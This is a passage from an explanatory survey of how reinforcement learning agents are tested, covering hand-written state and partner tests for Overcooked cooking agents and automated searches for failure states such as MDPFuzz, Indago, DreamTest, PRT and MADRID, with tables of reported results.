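| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for most of the difference in both coverage and bugs. The groups were small, and the testers rated how serious their own bugs were, although a separate rater gave nearly identical totals. People without templates sometimes tested the right ability but missed a bug because their examples were too similar. This is also a reason to vary the starting states in a kitchen.

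A list can help experienced teams too. In the same work, the Microsoft team that makes a commercial product for judging the sentiment of text spent about five hours with the method. The product had already been through many rounds of testing and repair, but the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about and thought of abilities it had never tested.

### Splitting the state into features

A game designer can build a similar list from the parts of a state. Of the five situations in Knott and colleagues' table, three are about what is on the counters, one is about what the agent is holding, and one is about the agent's location. None is mainly about the pot. The following procedure illustrates how someone might look for such gaps, but it isn't part of Knott and colleagues' method.

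Take five features of a kitchen with one pot, and give each four values:

- The agent holds nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup.
- The partner holds nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup.
- The pot is empty, holds two onions, is cooking or holds a finished soup.
- The counters are clear, hold one dish, hold one soup or are crowded with dishes.
- The agent is beside the pot, the onion dispenser or the serving area, or in a far corner.

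There are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Writing a pass condition for each would take far too long, but software testers have a way to choose a smaller set. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most failures in ordinary software, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. For example, a program might crash only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below some threshold. Testers can find such a fault without trying every combination, as long as every pair of values occurs together in at least one test.

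The five features form 10 pairs, and each pair of features has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. Each starting state covers 10 of them, one for each pair of features. At least 16 states are therefore necessary, and a carefully chosen set of 16 does cover all 160. To cover every combination of three values takes 64 states. Four of the 16 might look like this:

| Agent holds | Partner holds | Pot | Counters | Agent's position | Designer's decision |
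|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Onion | Two onions | One soup | Far corner | Test: pick up the soup and deliver it |
| Dish | Onion | Finished soup | Clear | By onion dispenser | Test: collect the soup |
| Soup | Nothing | Finished soup | Crowded with dishes | Far corner | Test: deliver the soup |
| Onion | Soup | Cooking | Clear | Far corner | Ambiguous: keep the onion for the next soup, or swap it for a dish |

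The third row shows why it helps to test combinations of features. An agent may deliver soup reliably in a tidy kitchen, and play well with empty hands in a kitchen cluttered with dishes, but fail when it has to carry soup through the clutter. Tests that changed one feature at a time would miss this failure.

Many of the 16 states will be ordinary. To find the unusual ones, the designer can count how often each of the 160 pairs occurred in recordings of the agent's training games. Pairs that rarely occurred are good places to start.

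The method still depends on the designer's choice of features and values. "Crowded with dishes" covers many arrangements, and an agent may fail in only a few of them. NIST's finding comes from ordinary programs, where a particular combination of conditions often triggers a fault. Nobody has shown that failures of learned policies involve so few factors, or that a neural network represents a kitchen with the features a person would choose. The designer therefore needs several variants of each row. The table also doesn't include the correct response, so someone has to choose one for each row or drop the row.

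### What the list leaves out

Knott and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete, but they argue that the usual alternative, averaging the score over ordinary games, covers only the edge cases that happen to come up. Designers can also add a test for each new failure they find or imagine.

This is a good defence of the tests while agents do badly on them, since an agent that can't get past a few dishes isn't robust, even if the list is missing other cases. The defence is weaker once agents pass, because a high score might mean either that they are robust or that their remaining failures lie outside the list. Knott and colleagues anticipate this and say that people should put more effort into better measures once high scores become routine.

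However, adding tests by hand is slow. Agashe and colleagues list as a limitation of their collection that a person must choose each new scenario and check it for ambiguity. They argue the work is worthwhile because careful selection makes the results more reliable.

The rule about obvious responses leaves a different gap, because ambiguous situations go untested. Knott and colleagues say they discarded relatively few situations for being ambiguous, and the rest were more than enough to test the agents of the time. But on a poster about the work, they describe the first step as finding situations where the desired behaviour is clear. Designers who look for clear cases from the start will have few unclear ones to discard, so the small number doesn't show that ambiguity is rare in play.

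The missing situations are probably important for a collaborative agent. For example, two chefs with empty hands and an empty pot have to divide the work, and several divisions are reasonable. An agent that changes its plan every time its partner moves would do badly there, but it could pass every test in which only one job remains. Knott and colleagues suggest that, as agents improve, designers could keep states like this one and accept any of several reasonable responses.

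## What have hand-written tests shown?

Knott and colleagues ran their tests on agents trained in several ways, to find out how robust the agents were and whether the tests gave information that an average score would miss. No trained agent scored above 65 per cent.

### The agents and their two scores

The experiment used the four kitchens designed for the new tests. Bottleneck has a narrow corridor, while Room is large, open and fairly easy to play in. In Center Objects, the best route runs through the middle, where there is usually space for one chef. In Center Pots, both chefs can easily reach the pots but have to go around them to reach anything else.

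Each agent learned to play in one kitchen with a computer model of a human partner. The researchers trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy in small steps. The agents had recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier timesteps, so they could in principle remember what a partner had been doing. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

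The partner models were built from games played by pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After games in which a player seemed not to be trying were removed, 28 to 31 remained for each kitchen. Half were used to make partners for training, and the other half were kept for evaluation.

Each agent received a test score and a validation reward. The validation reward was the average number of points the agent earned with 20 partner models it had not trained with. Ten of these imitated the players in the held-back games, and the other ten were planning programs with settings chosen by hand. This reward stood in for the average score researchers normally report.

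### Three attempts to make agents more robust

The starting point was an agent trained with a single imitator. An imitator is a network that learns to predict which action a person took in each recorded state, a method known as behaviour cloning. It has little to go on in states that the recordings don't contain, and it represents only one style of play. Knott and colleagues tried three changes:

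- **Starts from human games.** Each training game began in a state drawn from the recorded human games instead of the usual starting position.
- **A partner that plans.** The researchers replaced the imitator with the planning program that they also used to check the tests. They call it a Theory of Mind model because it can guess which job the other player is doing and plan around that. Its settings control how far ahead it looks, how often it pauses, and whether it gives way in a collision.
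- **A population of partners.** For each training game, the computer picked a partner at random from a group, usually of 20. The group consisted of imitators, planners or an equal mix.

They had five expectations, and the averages over the four kitchens bore out only some of them:

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| Test scores and validation reward will often disagree | Mostly supported |
| Starts from human games will raise state test scores | Supported |
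| A planner as partner will raise state test scores more than an imitator | Supported with ordinary starts, but not with starts from human games |
| Populations will raise test scores, especially on partner tests | Higher scores with imitators; no change or lower scores with planners |
| A mixed population will do better than imitators or planners alone | About level with imitators on the tests, but a higher validation reward |

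The planner result shows why a second measure is useful. Agents that trained with one planner and agents that trained with one imitator had nearly the same validation reward, but those trained with the planner did better on the state tests. The advantage disappeared when training games started from human states. Knott and colleagues suspect that the agents learned from those starts whatever they had been learning from the planner.

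The researchers were surprised that a population of planners didn't help. They suggested that the planners differed so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them, at least with a network of that size. But every measure slowly rose as they enlarged the population in steps up to 500 planners, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The comparison between one planner and 20 also changed both the number of planners and how their settings were chosen. The single planner had the settings that best matched human play, while the researchers had picked the settings of the 20 by hand to make them different.

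Results varied between the four kitchens in ways the averages don't show. The mixed population's higher validation reward came entirely from Bottleneck. In Center Pots, starting from human states lowered the partner test score of agents trained with a planner. Among agents that started from human states, those trained with a planner had slightly better state scores than those trained with an imitator in Room and Center Objects, but worse ones in Bottleneck. Four kitchens are too few to tell which of these differences would recur in other kitchens.

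### Does training on unusual states cost reward?

Starting from human games had the clearest effect. It raised the test score in all but one combination of test category and partner type. Validation reward, however, stayed level for agents that trained with imitators and fell for those that trained with planners. The conference version by Knott and colleagues groups the results by number of partners instead, and there the reward stayed level with one partner and fell with 20. A researcher who looked only at validation reward would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

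The practice might not have helped. Knott and colleagues point out that two people playing together may reach different states from a person playing with an agent, in which case the agent would practise in the wrong states. The higher scores show that the practice carried over to the tests, but the study's results include no games with people, so they don't show whether it carried over to those.

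Knott and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off between robustness and reward, in which agents gained the first and lost some of the second. They compare it with image classifiers, which can lose accuracy on ordinary pictures when they become harder to fool. Reward may fall because an agent that spends part of its training in cluttered kitchens gets less practice at the standard routine, and its small network has to handle both.

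Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often unusual states arise. Suppose they arise in a fraction *q* of games. The retrained agent earns *G* more points in those games and *L* fewer in all the others. It comes out ahead if:

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If *L* were 5 points and *G* were 100, for example, the agent would gain overall when unusual states arose in more than about 5 per cent of games. A fall in validation reward means the losses outweighed the gains with those 20 partner models. Human players might produce unusual states more or less often than the models do, which would shift the balance between gains and losses.

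Later experiments suggest that the cost is avoidable. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, trained agents in six Overcooked kitchens and then changed the starting state in up to three ways, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They compared ordinary self-play with training from varied starts. They also tried a two-stage method, in which a trained agent first learns to act in a cluttered kitchen roughly as it would in a tidy one, and then continues with reinforcement learning from a mixture of starts. The first stage is there because an agent that earns nothing in the clutter has no successes to learn from. The average scores over the six kitchens were:

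| Training | Usual start | Start with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with extra training time | 374 | 46 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 |
| Two stages | 418 | 249 |

Training from varied starts quadrupled the score in altered kitchens and lowered it by an average of only 6 points in ordinary ones. Changes in individual ordinary kitchens ranged from a 30-point loss to a 26-point gain. The two-stage method beat ordinary self-play from the usual start in all six kitchens, although in one the difference was within the margin of error.

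Wang and Liu had one policy control both chefs, so their scores measure changes in how well an agent plays with itself, not with an unfamiliar partner. Gessler and colleagues also tested their augmented agents with unfamiliar partners, and scores rose in both self-play and cross-play in the two kitchens with the most room for improvement. The drop in 2021 was real for the agents and validation partners tested, but it is weak evidence that handling odd states generally conflicts with playing well in ordinary ones.

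### Checking the tests themselves

At its most capable settings, the planner scored high on the state tests, which showed that a sensible player could pass most of them. Knott and colleagues also ran the suite on the imitators and on a version of the planner with settings fitted to the human games.

| Player | State tests | Partner tests | Partner tests that need memory | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
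| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | not given |
| Planner, fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Imitators of human players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The last two rows show perhaps the study's sharpest disagreement between validation reward and state tests. The fitted planner earned only 8 per cent more validation reward than the imitators, less than a third of a soup per game, but passed almost four times as many state tests.

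The planner passed 75 per cent of the tests in the memory column, which were supposed to require memory. That was more than any of the trained agents, even though they had a memory and the planner has almost none. Its only use of past events is to detect when it has been stuck for a while, and then it moves at random. Knott and colleagues take the high score as a sign that the tests reward reasonable behaviour. It also implies that many of these tests can be passed without working out what kind of partner is present. For example, if the partner has stopped playing, a chef who does the nearest unfinished job will take over the partner's work without noticing the absence.

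Models trained on human play failed 79 per cent of the state tests, even though the designers kept only situations in which they thought the right response would be obvious to a person. If the models copied people faithfully, people would fail these tests too, and the designers would have been wrong about what is obvious.

There are good reasons to blame the copies. The tests deliberately use states that are rare in ordinary games, so an imitator has few examples of them to learn from. After one mistake, it may reach a state for which it has no examples and make another. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) reports the same weakness, attributing poor rewards in Overcooked to imitator partners that struggle in novel states.

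Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, could compare imitators directly with the player they imitated because that player was a program. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and the imitators learned from half of those games. In five test kitchens, pairs of ordinary imitators scored zero, although the original player delivered soups there. They had learned mostly to wait, since waiting was the player's most common action. (Real people wait in about 55 per cent of timesteps, because the game runs faster than they can press keys.) The imitators did deliver soups when the researchers started with the network of an agent that already played well and trained it on the same games. Both kinds of imitator predicted the player's actions almost equally well, so a model can predict a player well and still be unable to do what the player does.

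Those imitators had a harder task than the ones in the 2021 study, which each learned a single kitchen and did earn points. But the comparison shows that an imitator's failure is weak evidence about the person it copied. The low scores are most likely due to flaws in the imitators.

This doesn't establish that people would pass, and neither does the fitted planner's 81 per cent, because programmers built in the planner's good sense and only its settings come from human games. A direct check would be to put people in the starting states and see what they do. They would need to be able to pause the game, because the designers' rule allows a person time to plan and a slow player could otherwise run out of time while doing the right thing. Knott and colleagues report no human scores on the suite.

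The study also leaves open whether an agent with a high test score is a better partner for people. Testing this would require a group of agents with different scores and enough human players to overcome the noise that spoiled the researchers' early trials.

### Later scores

Knott and colleagues published the code for their tests so that others could reuse and extend it. Only one later work, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart by Ruhdorfer (2023), appears to have published scores on a version of the suite. The thesis, *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, adapts the suite to two other kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders, with 15 tests in 112 variants.

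The thesis covers agents trained in self-play and agents trained with two kinds of partner population. In maximum-entropy training, the partners earn a bonus for behaving differently from one another. In hidden-utility training, the partners have preferences that the agent isn't told about. Ruhdorfer also trained versions of each agent that had to predict something about their partner, such as its next action or goal. The last row of the table includes these versions.

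| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages: state / partner / memory | Many Orders: state / partner / memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 53 / 0 |
| Self-play | 27 / 35 / 34 | 11 / 57 / 40 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 52 / 81 / 67 | 6 / 53 / 0 |
| Hidden-utility population | 45 / 76 / 77 | 53 / 77 / 74 |
| Best score by any agent | 61 / 81 / 84 | 53 / 84 / 74 |

The best agents passed more than 80 per cent of the partner tests in both kitchens but no more than 61 per cent of the state tests. They had all trained with varied partners, which may be why they did better on the partner tests. These results can't be compared with the 65 per cent from 2021 to show a trend, because the kitchens and many of the tests are different.

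An agent that acts at random passes 53 per cent of the partner tests in the Many Orders kitchen. In twelve test variants, the agent has to get out of its partner's way, and an agent moving at random will often do this by accident. The maximum-entropy agent also passes 53 per cent, which is therefore not evidence of skill, and its other two scores confirm that it had learned very little about this kitchen. Without the random agent for comparison, a reader could easily mistake 53 per cent for moderate skill.

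The hidden-utility agent in the table was released by its developers. Ruhdorfer trained another with their code, and its state score in Many Orders was 38 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the released agent. Its average reward with planner partners was 116, compared with 333. Ruhdorfer attributes the difference to chance variation in the training partners. If so, one agent's score is not a reliable measure of the method used to train it.

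Here too, a higher reward didn't always mean a higher test score. In Asymmetric Advantages, the released hidden-utility agent earned 277 points with the planners and passed 45 per cent of the state tests, while a maximum-entropy agent with two of the prediction tasks earned 274 points and passed 61 per cent. The two measures are still somewhat related, since the plain self-play agent did badly on both.

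Some researchers have written new scenarios instead of reusing the suite. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and Huang (2024) selected 41 moments in Overcooked to test whether a language model can spot a clash between the two chefs' plans and resolve it. Like the creators of the 2021 suite, they were responding to the practice of judging agents mainly by game score. But their results can't extend the series, because the scenarios test clashes between plans rather than unusual states.

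No scores on the suite seem to exist for the strongest recent agents. The agent Zhang and colleagues built in 2026 is an obvious candidate, because it trained with many partners and in many generated kitchens, and Knott and colleagues had argued that robustness to states would require variety in kitchens. In the 2026 study, 73 people played 200-timestep games with this agent and five others in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It earned the highest average return, and players rated it the most adaptable. Zhang and colleagues did not run the unit tests. If they had, a study of that size could also have shown whether agents that pass more tests do better with people.

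## How can a program search for states in which an agent fails?

A hand-written suite covers only the situations its designers thought of. A search program can try thousands of starting states that nobody would write down, and use the results to decide where to look next. Researchers have mostly developed such programs for agents that act alone, such as a simulated car or a walking robot. The programs share a loop:

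1. Propose a starting state, for example a car's position and heading and which spaces in a car park are occupied.
2. Run the agent from that state until the task ends.
3. Score the run, either as a pass or failure or with a number, such as total reward, that hints at how close the agent came to failing.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next starting state.

A failure in these studies is usually plain to see: a collision, a fall, or a task still unfinished at the time limit.

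### Why random sampling becomes expensive

The simplest search skips the last step and draws every starting state at random. If the agent fails from a fraction *p* of the states, the same arithmetic as for rare states in ordinary play gives *n*, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

With random testing, an agent that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many test runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a tester would need about 330,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the agent's entire training took. Finding a single fall by random sampling would take an average of 77 hours. When the researchers used a network that predicts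 failures to choose the starting states, they needed about 33 runs.

A search that favours difficult states no longer shows how often failures would occur in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with a weight for each run:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the probability that ordinary sampling draws that run's starting state, divided by the probability that the search draws it. If the search picks a state ten times as often as ordinary sampling would, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. On the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 runs to estimate the failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. The method works only if the tester knows how often each starting state ordinarily arises. The developers of a simulator can look that up, but nobody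 has such figures for a kitchen with human players.

### Fuzzing with MDPFuzz

Fuzzing is an old method of software testing in which a program makes small random changes to inputs and keeps the ones that provoke new behaviour. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to agents. They change only the starting state, because a change halfway through a run could produce a sequence of events that would never happen. Their program works as follows:

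1. Draw starting states at random to fill a pool, run the agent from each one and record its total reward.
2. Nudge each state slightly and run the agent again. The state's sensitivity is the change in reward divided by the size of the nudge.
3. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate the state by making a small random change, check that the result is valid, and run the agent from it.
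5. If the agent crashes, save the mutated state as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than the state it came from, or if the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. Return to step 3 until time runs out.

To judge whether a sequence is unfamiliar, the program uses a coverage model, which estimates how typical the sequence is of the runs so far:

density = *p*(*s*₀) × ∏ₜ *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ)

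The first term reflects how common the starting state is, and each fraction reflects how common it is to go from one state to the next. The program estimates these quantities by fitting sums of bell-shaped curves to the states it has seen. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so its starting state joins the pool. The program then updates the curves, and the density of the same run rises to 0.048, so a similar run would no longer count as unfamiliar.

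In 12-hour searches, the program found an average of 162 crashes by a self-driving agent and at least 80 by each of four other systems. Pang and colleagues then retrained an aircraft collision-avoidance system on the crashes they had found. A new search found 29 crashes, down from 139 before retraining, and the system's average reward from ordinary starting states stayed the same.

The MDPFuzz paper also reported that the coverage model helped to find more crashes, but *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion after fixing serious bugs in the original code. In three of the four original tasks, the corrected search found more failures without the coverage model. One of the bugs affected Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach a set of landmarks without colliding. The program stored the live game in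 its pool instead of a copy, so the pool filled up with final positions, in which the agents had already succeeded or crashed.

Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote the program from scratch and ran each method for 5,000 tests in each of seven tasks. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of them, with or without the coverage model. In every task, fuzzing without the model found at least as many failures as fuzzing with it. It found 175 per cent more in the aircraft task and 33 per cent more in the driving task. The coverage model also more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving, where the simulator itself is slow. Changing the model's settings did not help.

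One likely reason is that the density is a product of many fractions, so most values were either close to zero or enormous, and the threshold could only roughly distinguish between them. The useful parts seem to be the preference for sensitive states and the rule of keeping states that earn less reward. The replication did not test these two separately, so either could account for most of the benefit.

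### Predicting failures from the training log

MDPFuzz has to run the agent on every state it considers. Indago, a tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), avoids most of these runs by building on the prediction method of Uesato and colleagues. It trains a small neural network to predict the chance of failure from any starting state, using the log of the agent's training, which records each game's starting state and whether the agent failed. Indago leaves out the earliest games, in which the agent was acting almost at random and failed nearly everywhere.

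Indago then searches for states with a high predicted chance of failure, using either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing makes several slightly changed copies of a state, keeps the one with the highest prediction and repeats. A genetic algorithm works on a population of states, combining parts of promising ones and mutating the results. Both can start from failures recorded during training. They can also use the network's gradient to find which feature of the state affects the prediction most and in which direction to change it. In a parking task, for example, the gradient might show that turning the car further from its target space would raise the predicted chance of failure. Indago runs the agent only from the state that each search finally selects.

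The predictor can be poor and still be useful. In Parking, only 24 per cent of the logged states it flagged were failures, and it caught only 17 per cent of all failures. But the search needs only a rough indication of which direction is worse for the agent. These are the average numbers of failures among 100 selected starting states:

| Method of selection | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
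| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a large random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Both Indago rows use training failures as starting points and follow the gradient. The genetic algorithm finds the most failures, but many of them are alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the path the car took or the way the robot fell. In Driving, the 11 failures from hill climbing covered every group, while the 42 from the genetic algorithm covered 70 per cent of the groups on average and were heavily concentrated in some of them. A developer would probably learn more from the 11 hill-climbing failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by adding the variety of starting states as a second goal of the search.

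Biagiola and Tonella also ran the finished agent from states where it had failed in training. In Parking, this produced 31 failures, more than either version of Indago found. A search that starts from recorded failures could therefore score well just by returning them.

### Imagined rollouts, and two errors in earlier evaluations

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, found that such searches return old failures. In one driving search, on average, 36.8 of the 50 selected states made the agent fail, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the training log. The researchers therefore count a failure as new only if its starting state differs from that of every recorded failure. This rule still counts a tiny variation on an old failure as new, so they also group the failures by behaviour.

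The other error comes from outdated labels. The log records whether the agent failed at that point in training, but earlier evaluations used that result as the correct label for the finished agent. When Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent from the same states, the result changed for 2 per cent of them in Parking, 8 per cent in Humanoid and 10 per cent in Driving. Most of the changes in Parking were from failure to pass, as expected of an agent that had improved, and the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. In Driving, however, more results changed from pass to failure than the reverse. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since the driving simulator can give different results from the same start and the researchers ran each state only once. Biagiola and Tonella had run each selected state ten times in their driving and humanoid simulators, and counted a failure only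 if the agent failed in more than half of the runs.

DreamTest predicts failures differently from Indago. Indago's network sees only the starting state and the result, while DreamTest also learns from every step in between. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will do next and how the environment will respond. From a proposed starting state, the model predicts an action, then the next state, then another action, and so on. This produces an imagined rollout without running either the simulator or the agent. At each step *t*, the model also estimates the probability *e*ₜ that the run ends there, and gives a score *f*ₜ between 0 and 1 for how likely such an ending is to be a failure. The score for the starting state *c* is:

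*s*(*c*) = average over the imagined rollouts of Σₜ *e*ₜ*f*ₜ

The search sends the highest-scoring states to the real simulator. Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with Indago's predictor and several other kinds of predictor. The ranking score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 if a predictor ranks every failing state above every passing one, and about equal to the failure rate if the order is random.

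| Task | Failure rate | Ranking score: DreamTest | Ranking score: best rival | New failures in 50 runs: DreamTest | New failures in 50 runs: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.177 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.304 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found at most four new failures in Humanoid and fewer than one in each of the other tasks. The differences between DreamTest and the best alternative in Humanoid could be due to chance. The counts of new failures come from the best search method for each task, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. DreamTest did best with hill climbing in Parking, but in Driving it did best by ranking 3,000 random states. With a genetic algorithm in Driving, it found only 3.8 new failures, while two of the simpler predictors found 5.5 and 6.7. Xu and colleagues suggest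 that DreamTest's accurate predictions kept the search close to known failures.

Removing the imagined rollouts lowered the ranking score in Driving from 0.393 to 0.177, measured against the original labels. The version without rollouts was trained to judge the starting state directly, using what the world model has learned. In Humanoid the score hardly changed, probably because the robot's initial pose largely determines whether it falls. An agent in a cluttered kitchen is probably more like the driver, since its failure develops over many steps.

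A world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, and the best results came from using ten of them. Training them is worthwhile when each test run is slow or needs a person. Overcooked runs quickly with a simulated partner, so world models would save less time there.

### Testing the edges first

Fuzzing uses rewards to detect when the agent is getting closer to failure, but a well-trained agent may earn nearly the same reward everywhere. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns 500 points, however close the pole came to falling. Overcooked may give equally little guidance in short rollouts, because the only reward comes from delivering a soup.

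In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) use the tester's knowledge of the task instead. Their method, PRT, assumes that the agent is most likely to fail where the task is hardest, which is often at the edge of the permitted range. In Cart Pole, for example, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and both the cart and pole moving as fast as the range allows. PRT tries such values first, then spreads its tests evenly over the rest of the range.

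Suppose a starting state has one feature, between 0 and 1, and PRT has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT next picks a value at or very near 1, because 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest test, farther than any other value. It then picks a value near 0.5, the middle of the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.2 away from the nearest test. For states with several features, PRT begins with the feature that has the widest gap and chooses a value for it. Using only earlier tests with similar values of that feature, it then finds the widest gap in another feature, and continues until every feature has a value. If the hardest values lie in the middle of the range, the tester can set PRT to start there.

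PRT ignores the results of earlier runs, so it could produce the whole list of tests before the agent runs once. Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and four other methods. CureFuzz is a variant of MDPFuzz that replaces the coverage model with a curiosity score. G-Model trains a generative model to produce test cases, and QD searches for starts that lead to different kinds of behaviour. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repeats:

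| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks, although its lead over CureFuzz and QD in Humanoid could be due to chance. The averages are rough because they come from twenty repeats. Random testing in Humanoid took 1,261 tests on average to find a failure, but in a separate test 112 of 100,000 random starts led to failure, which implies an average of about 893. Compared with 893, PRT saves about 40 per cent of the tests in Humanoid instead of nearly 60.

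In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. The researchers expected the hardest starts to be in the middle of the range, with the car at rest in the valley, but the failures were some distance away. MDPFuzz found them by following the low rewards that surrounded them. It averaged 96 tests, but that count excludes the 2,000 successful runs it needed for its initial pool. With those included, it would have used about as many tests as random testing.

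In Overcooked, the number of objects on the counters has an obvious upper limit, but what a chef is holding has no highest or lowest value. To apply PRT, a designer would therefore have to decide which values make the task harder.

### What each method needs

All four methods need a simulator, or a real system, that can start from a chosen state. None needs access to the agent's neural network, unlike some other methods, such as STARLA and DRLFuzz, which Lin and colleagues describe as using the agent's internal estimates of future reward. The methods differ in the other information they need:

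| Method | Other information needed | Runs of the agent | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | States and rewards from each run | 5,000 per task in the replication | Sometimes concentrated in groups; random testing found a wider range in two tasks |
| Indago | Starting states and results from training | 100 selected states, with ten runs each if results vary | Wide with hill climbing, narrower with a genetic algorithm |
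| DreamTest | Step-by-step records of training | 50 | Usually wider than rival predictors, but narrow in Driving with a genetic algorithm |
| PRT | Which starts are hardest | 63 to 525 on average before the first failure | Tests spread evenly; variety of failures unknown |

The run counts come from different agents and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Xu and colleagues did compare DreamTest directly with MDPFuzz. In Parking, MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure in 50 runs, with or without its coverage model, which is about the same as random testing. But a fuzzer has little chance to learn from its results in only 50 runs.

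Almost all the agents in these studies act alone, so researchers would need separate experiments to show that the methods work for collaborative agents. Coop Navi is the exception, but its three agents trained together and the search tests them as one system. It doesn't test how one of them would cope with an unfamiliar partner.

A partner would complicate each method. Total reward depends on both players, so a fuzzer might collect states that are difficult only for the partner. A failure predictor needs a log with many starting states, but an agent that starts every training game from the same position produces a log with only one. The agents that Gessler and colleagues trained from stored states would produce a more useful log, but it would record how each agent performs with a copy of itself. DreamTest would also have to predict the partner's actions, and a wrong prediction could lead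 the rest of the rollout into states that the real pair would never reach.

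## How does the search work when several agents must cooperate?

When a team scores badly from some starting state, the cause may be one player, a clash between players, or a position from which no team could have done well. A search that only collects low scores cannot tell these causes apart. MADRID, a search program tested on simulated football, accounts for hopeless positions by having other teams play from the same state. DisQ filters starting states for testing by looking for disagreement between teammates' own forecasts of the team's score. Both methods test players that trained together, not an agent with an unfamiliar partner.

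### MADRID's grid of football positions

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a team policy for Google Research Football, an eleven-a-side game with an offside rule. Copies of one neural network control TiZero's ten outfield players, and the game's own program controls the goalkeeper. TiZero had trained for 45 days, largely by playing against itself, and easily beat earlier learned teams.

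A starting state gives the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and files each state under the cell that contains the ball. It keeps a separate set of 160 cells for each of 51 reference policies, which are other teams to compare with TiZero. These are 48 earlier versions of TiZero, saved during its training, and the game's three built-in bots (easy, medium and hard). In total there are 8,160 cells, each holding at most one state.

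The search uses MAP-Elites, a general method that keeps the best solution found so far in every cell of a grid. Here the "best" state is the one with the highest regret, where TiZero does worst compared with the reference policy. The program works as follows:

1. Place the players and the ball at random to create some starting states, estimate TiZero's regret in each, and store them in their cells.
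2. Pick a stored state, along with the reference policy it belongs to.
3. Mutate the state by shifting every player and the ball by a small random amount.
4. Play short matches from the new state to estimate the regret.
5. Find the cell for the new ball position. Store the new state there if the cell is empty or if the state already there has a lower regret.
6. Return to step 2.

The grid keeps the search from filling up with copies of one failure, which happened with Indago's genetic algorithm in the driving task. A new state competes only with states that have the ball in the same part of the pitch. A weakness found in one cell can also lead to one in the next cell if a mutation moves the ball across the boundary. Samvelyan and colleagues used CMA-ME, a refined version of MAP-Elites that adjusts its mutations based on which earlier ones succeeded. A search of 5,000 iterations took about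 eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

### Estimating regret from match results

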